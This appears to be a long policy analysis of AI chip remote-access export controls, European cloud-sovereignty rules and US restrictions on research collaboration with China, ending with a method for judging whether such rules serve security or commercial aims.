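In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The idea came from a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rented American servers. The 2024 proposal added a requirement that providers report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

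The proposal would have been fairly mild, since most customers could have identified themselves and carried on renting. It would also have done little about the problem described here. It covered American providers and their foreign resellers, but not a Malaysian company with its own chips, and a Chinese firm that gave its real name would usually have been allowed to rent.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting the Commerce Department control remote access as it controls shipments. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill in 2025, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it on 4 December among the measures still pending.

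### Which data centres need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule without waiting for the Act. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public comments on it. It also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091 on model weights. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, as a recent executive order requires.)

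The new rule controls renting indirectly, through the supply of chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The rule applies to data centres anywhere abroad and covers access through a middleman, such as a reseller in Singapore. BIS will review applications case by case.

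The rule measures computing power in units of total processing performance, or TPP. Roughly,

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Computing power counts as significant above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the count includes "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility.

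BIS says it wants to stop the training and running of advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. For training, 760 H100s is a low threshold. Running at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training job, they would perform a little under 10^25 operations in a year. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations specified in the abandoned Diffusion Rule.

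There are still two reasons to set the threshold that low. First, a customer could rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators, although training one model across separate sites is slow. Second, running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, so a few hundred chips could support a good deal of hacking. The second reason would be more convincing if the rule distinguished hacking from other work, but a Chinese carmaker that simulates crashes on 800 H100s also exceeds the limit.

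The rule's only exception for civilian use covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. This fits the evidence of danger, because product recommendations do not threaten security. Compliance is hard to check, however, because the same chips can run a recommender system during the day and train a language model overnight.

### Where a customer has its headquarters

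The rule classifies companies that rent chips by where they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters, as existing controls do for companies that buy chips. A Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore counts as Chinese, while a Malaysian company with Chinese engineers does not.

Operators and chip sellers also have to look into direct or indirect ownership and control by people in the listed countries. A Chinese fund's 20% stake in a Singapore start-up does not by itself move the start-up's headquarters to China, but it gives the operator a reason to ask who runs the company. The hardest cases will be firms that started in China and moved abroad. Because registering an office in Singapore takes little effort, a cautious operator will want to know where the managers work.

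### Five countries with a separate licence requirement

The rule treats Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of these countries, or to transfer them within one of them, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

Companies are exempt from this requirement if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the chip supplier files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Exempt companies still need a separate licence to serve Chinese customers.

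Suppose a Malaysian company is building a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A local university wants to rent 300 H100s for medical research, and the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm wants 1,000 to train a language model.

1. The company orders its chips. The seller needs a licence because the destination is Malaysia, and would need one even if the university were the only customer.
2. The university's 300 chips come to about 4.7 million TPP. They don't count towards the 12 million, because the university is not Chinese.
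3. The subsidiary's 1,000 chips do count, because its parent is in China. They come to 15.8 million TPP, so the seller needs a licence on this ground as well.
4. If the subsidiary rents 700 chips instead, or 11.1 million TPP, the second ground disappears. The first remains.
5. A year later the subsidiary asks for another 100 chips, which takes it to 12.6 million. Nothing crosses a border, but export law treats a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a transfer. The data centre now has to get a licence itself.

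If the data centre had already been providing the 1,000 chips before the rule came out, it would have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The position changes if an American cloud company owns the building:

| Owner and customers | Licence because of Malaysia | Licence because of Chinese customer |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian owner, university only | Yes | No |
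| Malaysian owner, university and 700 chips for the subsidiary | Yes | No |
| Malaysian owner, university and 1,000 chips for the subsidiary | Yes | Yes |
| American owner, university only | No, with reports | No |
| American owner, university and 1,000 chips for the subsidiary | No, with reports | Yes |

A Malaysian company has to wait for a licence to serve the university and an American competitor does not, even though the university is no more dangerous in the first row than in the fourth.

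### Supervision or an advantage for American clouds

The security argument for this difference is that an American company is easier to supervise. It has executives and bank accounts in the United States, within reach of prosecutors, and it has a lot to lose. A small operator set up last year in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, may have no executives or accounts in the United States and little to lose. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* found similar reasoning in the Biden administration's rule, which it said aimed to move advanced chips into "narrow, auditable corridors".

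There is evidence of the problem that supervision is meant to solve. Nanos and colleagues, writing for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. The Malaysian government says it lacks the records to enforce the American rules.

American cloud providers also gain less from the rule than they would from a plain protectionist measure. When a Malaysian operator turns away a Chinese firm that wants 5,000 chips, an American operator in Malaysia can't take the contract without a licence either.

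American clouds do gain an advantage with everyone else. A bank in Jakarta or a hospital in São Paulo that needs AI computing quickly has a reason to choose the supplier that can get chips without a licence. In 2025, SemiAnalysis thought the Diffusion Rule might similarly shift chips to "major US Hyperscalers operating overseas", meaning the largest cloud companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the security case and also describes promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology as a national commitment.

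The exemption also fits the supervision argument poorly because it depends only on where a company is headquartered. A Japanese cloud company with an excellent compliance record would need a licence to equip a data centre in Thailand, even if it offered to file the same monthly reports. A rule concerned only with supervision could exempt any operator that accepted American audits and penalties.

The rule also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States, because it covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese customer could train the same model on chips that an American company installs in Virginia and rents out. An innocent explanation is that BIS may lack the legal power to go further without the Remote Access Security Act. If Congress passed the Act and Commerce still left American data centres alone, the protectionist explanation would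 be much stronger.

Commerce could settle a good part of the argument by publishing figures it has or could collect. If American-owned data centres in the five countries have lost fewer chips, or hosted fewer hidden Chinese customers, than well-run foreign ones, the exclusion has a factual basis. Data on licence decisions would help too. If a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers and good records gets its licence in three weeks, the disadvantage is small and looks like a by-product of checking. If such operators wait nine months while American ones expand, security is a poor explanation for the disadvantage. It would also be useful to know whether BIS inspects any of the American companies' sites, because requiring reports does not amount to supervision if nobody checks them.

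The timing also suggests a political motive. The rule came out days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed. (Huang has since returned.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late against the company. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on 12 November that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

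BIS then announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The danger is no less real for that, and officials had been working on remote access for some time. But the rule's origin may explain why it came into force before anyone outside government could comment on the threshold or the exclusion. Commerce relied on the 2018 export control law to skip prior comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS's response to them will give some evidence of how committed it is to each part of the rule.

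### Reactions in Malaysia and the chip industry

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

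The government's first response was to cooperate. On 18 November, the day before the rule was due to take effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they affect services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) added that the ministry would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements.

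By December the government was more critical. Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the controls without knowing who was importing the chips, and asked the United States for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). This supports the American claim that local supervision is weak. It also suggests an easy remedy: American exporters know who their customers are, and Washington could share that information. Under the new rule, the United States threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and other penalties, so it ought to give them what they need to prevent evasion.

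The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because although the rule does not forbid a Chinese company to build a data centre in Johor, it gives the US government a say in whether the data centre gets American chips. The company could use Huawei chips instead, which would not increase American influence over how anyone uses them.

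Some of the economic damage came before the rule. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that on 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, bankers said about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. Lenders were reacting to the smuggling investigation and the prospect of controls, so the rule's terms cannot explain the whole slowdown. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

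Some chip sellers have gone further than the rule requires. They have told neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they won't supply them if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The rule would allow those firms about 760 H100s at a data centre, and more for recommender systems. But refusing is safer for a seller because it loses only one contract, while miscalculating a customer's TPP could lead to a violation and prosecution.

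A Chinese logistics company that wants 50 chips to plan delivery routes can therefore lose its supplier even though the rule doesn't restrict its rental, and it has no licence refusal to appeal. BIS could reduce the problem by stating publicly that small rentals are lawful and by protecting sellers who make reasonable checks. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important topics in industry comments. It also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of past rentals "contestable", which gives operators another reason to worry about existing customers.

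### European ownership and data-location rules

The US government trusts American cloud companies partly because it can give them legal orders, which is also why European governments worry about them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Paris. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models added the risk that a service might stop overnight.

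France addresses these risks through SecNumCloud, a certificate from its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Besides technical security, the 2022 version sets conditions on who controls the provider:

- The provider must have its headquarters in the EU.
- No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of it, and such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%.
- The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU.

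The ownership limits do more for security than the location requirement. Keeping data in France protects it from a foreign police raid on the server, but not from an American order to a company that can read the data from Seattle. A location rule alone would mostly benefit the owners of data centres in France.

The ownership limits are crude. An American investor with 30% of a French company usually cannot make it hand over customers' files, while a European company with a large American business may be open to pressure from American courts. The limits also do not improve a provider's defences against ordinary hackers, so the certificate still needs its technical requirements.

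SecNumCloud allows services built on American technology. In December 2025 S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, received the certificate for a service that it runs on Google's cloud software. This is some evidence that the French rule is not purely protectionist. However, Google had to accept a European company as the operator and share the revenue, whereas a French cloud company can sell its service directly. S3NS also needs updates from Google, so the arrangement protects the data better than it protects the supply of new software.

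Whether the requirement is proportionate depends partly on which data it covers. A French law of 2024 requires state bodies that use commercial clouds to protect particularly sensitive data from access by foreign governments. This includes data whose exposure could harm public order, health or people's lives. The requirement is proportionate for patients' records, where the danger is easy to describe, but it would not be for a town library's catalogue, which is of no use to American intelligence.

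The EU has not agreed on a common cloud certificate. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been drafting one, and earlier drafts included French-style ownership conditions at the highest level. France wanted to keep these conditions, but other governments, including the Dutch and Irish, objected, partly because they feared losing access to the best services. A March 2024 draft dropped the conditions, but the EU had still not adopted the scheme at the end of 2025.

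In its own €180 million cloud tender in October 2025, the European Commission scored bidders on eight aspects of "sovereignty", including exposure to foreign law, control of operations and the origin of components. Scoring is less severe than exclusion because a provider can make up for a weakness. One of the eight aspects was environmental sustainability, which is a reasonable criterion for a buyer but doesn't protect against a foreign court order. Counting it as part of sovereignty makes it harder to tell how much security influenced the award of a contract.

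The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission announced in April 2025 and planned to propose by early 2026, also mixed industrial policy with security. One aim was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by making permits easier to get. That aim needs no security argument. Another was to ensure that highly critical uses could run on secure cloud capacity based in the EU. The evidence for the French rule can also support a preference for European providers in those uses. If the preference covered all public contracts, it would mostly protect European cloud companies from competition for contracts involving data that no foreign government wants.

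## Restrictions on international AI research

Governments also use security rules to limit whom scientists may hire, write papers with or visit. University researchers publish most of their findings, and foreign intelligence services can read them as easily as anyone else. A government that imposes such limits therefore has to explain what a rival would gain from working with the scientists that it could not get from reading their papers.

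### How the rules reach a laboratory

Suppose a professor in Ohio studies how to train language models on fewer chips. The professor wants to hire a doctoral student from China and write a paper with a colleague at Beihang University, a Beijing university with close ties to the Chinese military.

1. The student needs a visa. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive technical fields, according to Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*. A 2020 presidential proclamation also bars graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of putting civilian technology to military use.
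2. If the student will see controlled technology, such as a chip maker's unpublished designs, the university may need a deemed export licence.
3. A federal grant brings conditions. The professor must disclose foreign funding and posts. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the professor also may not join a "malign" foreign talent programme, such as one that pays researchers to hand over intellectual property without permission.
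4. Beihang is on the Entity List, so the professor needs a licence to send it controlled equipment or technology. The two can still write a paper together if the work involves neither.

National guidance also tends to recommend that academics investigate a partner's military links and check names against sanctions lists (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). These checks don't forbid a project, but a cautious academic may choose a partner from a country that raises fewer security concerns.

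Visa policy is also hard to plan around. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later President Trump talked of welcoming 600,000 Chinese students.

China mostly restricts people who want to leave. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal confidential work or be detained by American authorities. The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company held their passports. In 2026 Beijing reportedly stopped the founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving, which complicated Meta's plan to buy the company, according to ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott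 of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026).

These accounts come from the press rather than published rules, so outsiders can't easily assess the restrictions and the people affected can't easily challenge them. Taking someone's passport is also severe, because it prevents family holidays abroad as well as meetings with foreign competitors.

### NSDD-189 and its exceptions

American policy has officially favoured open research since the Cold War. In 1985 the Reagan administration issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, unlike proprietary research or product development. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental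 research, the agency that funds it must classify it. The government may not restrict how scientists conduct or report such research if it is unclassified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

Reagan administration officials defended open research on security grounds. They believed that American security depended on scientific leadership, and that science needed the free exchange of ideas. They accepted that Soviet-bloc intelligence services were targeting American universities, but a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that open research contributed little to the technology reaching the Soviet Union.

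Later administrations kept the directive. In 2001 the national security adviser confirmed that it would stay in effect while the government reviewed its export controls (Rice 2001, *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*). In a 2010 memo quoted by the First Amendment Coalition, the Defense Department told officials not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless the research was classified.

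In practice the directive protects less than it seems to, because it relies on classification, which controls information, while most of the newer rules control people and institutions. If the government refuses a student a visa, the student's professor may still publish anything, so the refusal doesn't conflict with the directive's wording, even though it may prevent the research. Congress can also add restrictions by statute, as it did in 2022 with the rule on talent programmes.

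The protection also depends on freedom to publish. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains that NSDD-189 was intended to keep both the conduct and the results of fundamental research free of deemed export restrictions. But if a company funds a project and reserves the right to block publication, the project no longer qualifies, and a foreign student may need a licence to work on any controlled technology in it. This affects AI more than most fields because companies pay for so much of the research. NSDD-189 has never covered work that a company such as OpenAI funds and carries out itself.

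### Proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress want to restrict collaboration itself. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that included the SAFE Research Act. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked with institutions controlled by a foreign adversary in the previous five years, including by co-writing papers. Congress left the act out of the final defence law that December.

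The Chinese state runs most of the country's universities, so under the act the Ohio professor could have lost a grant because of a paper on weather forecasting. The act would also have penalised people for work that was legal when they did it. Senator Hawley's 2025 bill on trade in AI models goes further in one respect, by also prohibiting joint AI research with Chinese organisations, and like the act it does not distinguish between military laboratories and medical schools.

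### Theft, hidden military ties and defence research

Supporters of restrictions can point to real cases. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. The case is strong evidence that people steal AI technology for China's benefit, but it offers little evidence about university research. Google did not intend to publish those files, and limiting co-authorship would not have protected them.

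Prosecutors have also accused visiting researchers of hiding military links. In 2020 they charged Ye Yanqing, who had studied at Boston University, with concealing a post as a lieutenant in the Chinese army. Ye had already returned to China, so no court tested the charge. The Justice Department dropped similar cases against five other researchers in 2021.

Joint work with defence laboratories is the best reason to restrict research itself. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party counted more than 1,400 papers published over two years that had both US Defense Department funding and Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry.

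Even if such a team publishes all its results, the Chinese partner learns things that papers rarely include, such as which approaches failed or how to operate an instrument. The Pentagon has good reason not to pay for teaching those things to a rival's weapons designers. It could prevent this with a grant condition that names the laboratories concerned, without restricting the weather forecasters.

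### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

The broadest American attempt to deal with these dangers was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to stop economic espionage. Many of the cases against academics concerned failure to disclose Chinese affiliations on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that officials openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged about two dozen. Those charged included Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whose laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

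In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, found very little evidence that anyone had prematurely transferred actual trade secrets to China. The US Department of Justice formally ended the initiative on 23 February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

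The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, began its own investigations in August 2018. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*). A public funder has a legitimate interest in undisclosed foreign money, because a scientist might be paid twice for the same working hours. But that is a problem of honesty, which can arise without anyone passing on a secret. In 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers (*Pandora's Box*).

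### Measuring the effect on scientists

Researchers have studied the consequences for science in different ways:

| | Jia and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Flynn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People studied | 35,140 US life scientists with earlier Chinese co-authors | 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities | Ethnically Chinese students and scientists in technical fields |
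| Comparison group | 78,086 life scientists with other foreign co-authors | None | Students and scientists of other ethnicities |
| Period | 2015–2021 | December 2021 to March 2022 | 2008–2019 |
| Main results | 2% fewer papers, 10% fewer citations | 61% had thought about leaving the US | 15% less likely to start a US doctorate, 8–11% lower output |

Jia and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. They chose the groups by whom each scientist had written with between 2010 and 2014, well before the investigations. The basic calculation uses the average number of citations that a scientist's papers from a single year have received:

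1. For scientists with Chinese co-authors, the average fell from 342 for papers published in 2015–2018 to 128 for papers published in 2019–2021. Some fall was inevitable, because newer papers have had less time to collect citations.
2. For the comparison group, it fell from 106 to 44, or to about 42% of its earlier level.
3. If the first group's average had also fallen to 42%, it would have been about 143. The actual figure of 128 is roughly 10% lower.

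The result stayed about the same when the researchers adjusted for differences such as earlier productivity and ethnicity. It doesn't show whether the affected scientists did less important work or whether others became reluctant to cite them. In interviews with 12 scientists, several said they had become unwilling to start projects with Chinese colleagues, and two had lost NIH funding for several years.

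The main difficulty is the pandemic, because China's border closure may have disrupted the first group's work more. Jia and colleagues reply that the gap began to narrow in 2019, and that leaving out papers about COVID doesn't change the result. They also found larger declines in fields that relied more on NIH money, which border closures don't obviously explain. The timing argument is weaker for citations than for numbers of papers, because papers from 2019 collected most of their citations after the pandemic began.

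Using data that end in 2019, before the pandemic, Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American doctoral programme after 2016. The average for all students was about 24%. Among graduates of top universities, the decline was 5.7 points. Many students went to other English-speaking countries instead, while enrolment in China did not rise.

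They also found that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States published 8% fewer papers than similar colleagues, and 11% fewer in American journals. China-based scientists who had relied heavily on American research showed no significant fall in output. If the aim was to slow Chinese science, these figures suggest the harm fell mainly on the United States, at least until 2019.

However, the declines began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the main visa restrictions. They also affected researchers with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom had probably grown up in the United States. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were reacting more to perceived hostility than to formal rules. Research-security policy therefore can't explain the whole loss, and repealing the rules might not reverse it. The study also relies on names to guess ethnicity,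 and its student data cover only people who chose to post a CV online.

The survey by Xie and colleagues provides more direct evidence of fear. It found that 72% of the scientists who responded did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States, and 65% worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them, and most of that group feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to avoid grants, so the result is more relevant to AI than a study of biologists.

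The survey can't establish how common these feelings were among all Chinese-origin scientists, because frightened people may have been more willing to answer. Xie and colleagues say that this and other biases probably exaggerated the harm. They also can't fully separate the effects of the investigations from those of the hostility of the pandemic years. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67% chose government investigations and 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence. But fear of doing research still predicted a wish to leave after the analysis allowed for personal insults.

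The same paper used 2.3 million publications to track scientists who moved back to China. The number returning was already rising steadily before 2018, and after that year it rose somewhat faster in most fields. Better salaries and laboratories in China would explain much of the earlier rise.

The studies give good evidence that suspicion of Chinese-origin scientists damaged American research, but weaker evidence about how much of the damage the formal rules caused. None of them measures how much theft the investigations prevented. Many of the cases involved paperwork rather than theft, and prosecutors would have to explain this even if they argued that deterrence is hard to measure.

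### Fewer joint AI papers, or a smaller share?

American and Chinese AI researchers can write more papers together even as those papers become a smaller share of the total. Reports that the two groups are drifting apart often confuse these measures. For example, if joint papers rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a year while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of joint papers grows by 10% but their share falls from 2% to 1.1%.

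Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told The Wire China that the share has fallen in recent years (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked in 2017–2021. They describe 2022–2025 as a "strategic bifurcation", with separate networks forming around China and the United States. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries.

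The evidence that the number of joint papers has fallen is less clear. The Wire China reports that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019. But Stanford's AI Index, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, counted 2.1% more joint papers in 2021 than in 2020. The study treats this growth, the slowest since 2010, as a sign of contraction, although the number was still rising. A data company's analysis of research up to 2024 found that China was still the strongest AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the EU (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*).

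The falling share of joint papers may also have causes other than security policy. Authors based in China wrote 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing society, published in 2025, twice their share in 2020. As Chinese universities hire more experts, their researchers have less need of partners in the United States, so the share of joint papers would fall even without government restrictions. The decline is consistent with the studies of fear, but it does not by itself show that security policy is responsible.

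### IEEE in 2019 and NeurIPS in 2026

Scientific societies sometimes restrict researchers more than the law requires. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List. IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes many leading journals, responded by barring Huawei employees from reviewing and editing papers. The China Computer Federation suspended ties with IEEE.

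IEEE asked the Commerce Department whether export controls applied to its publishing, learned that they did not, and lifted its restrictions on Huawei employees on 2 June (South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees*). IEEE said it had only wanted to protect its members from legal risk, according to Pandaily's *IEEE Lifts Ban on Huawei Employees*.

NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, made a similar mistake seven years later. On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs it published a handbook that linked to a broad US sanctions database and implied that organisations listed there, including the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, could not submit papers. Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier rules had covered only the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans may do almost no business.

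The foundation withdrew the wider restriction after four days. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only those on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals and people who represent or are affiliated with them, because reviewing a paper counts as a service to its author. About 873 Chinese entities are on that list, according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

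The Chinese response lasted much longer than the restriction. Even after the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology withdrew travel funding and refused to count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as academic achievements. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Some Chinese institutions also saw a chance to promote Chinese conferences.

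No American official had ordered either society to exclude these researchers. The lawyers' caution resembles that of the chip sellers who refuse all Chinese business. The Commerce Department cleared up the confusion at IEEE in less than two weeks. If Commerce and the Treasury maintained a plain public statement of which sanctions lists affect peer review, future conference organisers would not have to guess.

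### Safety research that rivals can share

A general ban on collaboration would also stop research that makes both the United States and China safer. American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI safety. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American researchers in the field, though most of the American researchers' papers have no foreign co-author.

Bucknall and colleagues ask which parts of this research rivals can share without helping each other build dangerous systems. They consider four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities in general, for example through a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful. It might help a rival catch up. It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers study to protect it. Or a partner might use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in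 shared software.

They then apply these risks to four kinds of research:

| Research | Example | Main danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments push standards that favour their own companies |
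| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or testing software | A partner uses them to build more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help make a chemical weapon | The tests reveal secret knowledge about weapons |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Writing a protocol mostly means recording what both sides already know, so neither has to hand over a model or a secret. Verification can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries flew over each other's territory with cameras limited to an agreed resolution. The developers of an AI verification tool could reduce the risk of a backdoor by publishing its code and paying outsiders to find flaws.

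Sharing a safety device with an enemy has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons, and both countries benefited if neither had an accident.

The judgement on evaluations is more debatable, because the category includes very different tests. Sharing a test of whether a model lies to its users could be quite safe, but a detailed test of skill at making nerve agents could teach someone to make them. American experts in informal talks with Chinese counterparts have suggested testing and red-teaming as realistic places to start, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Some Chinese experts fear that joint tests would let American intelligence collect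 information about Chinese companies, especially if testers could examine a model's weights and training data. Testing only a model's answers would reveal less, but each side might then doubt that the other had submitted its real model.

Rivals could avoid part of this problem by sharing methods and running the tests separately. An American laboratory could publish a test for deception, and a Chinese developer could use it on an unreleased model without giving anyone else access to the model. With open-weight models, either side can check the other's results. A rule that refused funding to anyone who wrote a paper with a Chinese university would discourage even this kind of work, but restrictions limited to military laboratories, weapons knowledge and unreleased models would leave room for it.

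## Signs that tell a security motive from a commercial one

Many restrictions on AI help companies in the country that imposes them, whatever the motive behind them. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes how Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that Nvidia's H200 chips could not enter the country. This helped Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative. But it also made China less dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off, so a government concerned only with security might have done the same. Huawei's gain is therefore poor evidence that Beijing's motive was commercial.

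### How much a sign is worth

A sign counts as evidence only if it is more likely under one motive than under the other. The calculation is

*odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign if the motive is commercial / chance of the sign if it is security)*

Suppose a government bans foreign translation software from its offices. All the figures here are invented.

1. An analyst starts by thinking the two motives equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.
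2. Domestic software companies gain from the ban. The analyst expects this in 90% of commercially motivated bans, but also in 75% of sincere ones. The odds rise to 1.2, which makes a commercial motive 55% likely.
3. The ban exempts a domestic program that sends documents to the same foreign data centre as the banned ones. The analyst expects such an exemption in 40% of commercial bans and 10% of sincere ones. The odds rise to 4.8, or 83%.
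4. Officials then show that the domestic program encrypts documents before sending them. A sincere government might well exempt such a program, so the analyst raises the 10% to 35%. The odds fall to about 1.4, or 58%.

The exemption was the main evidence of a commercial motive until someone offered an innocent explanation for it. Such an explanation doesn't have to be proved to weaken the evidence, but it does have to fit the facts of the case. The analyst should also avoid treating the exemption and the gain to domestic companies as independent evidence, since the exemption is one reason those companies gain.

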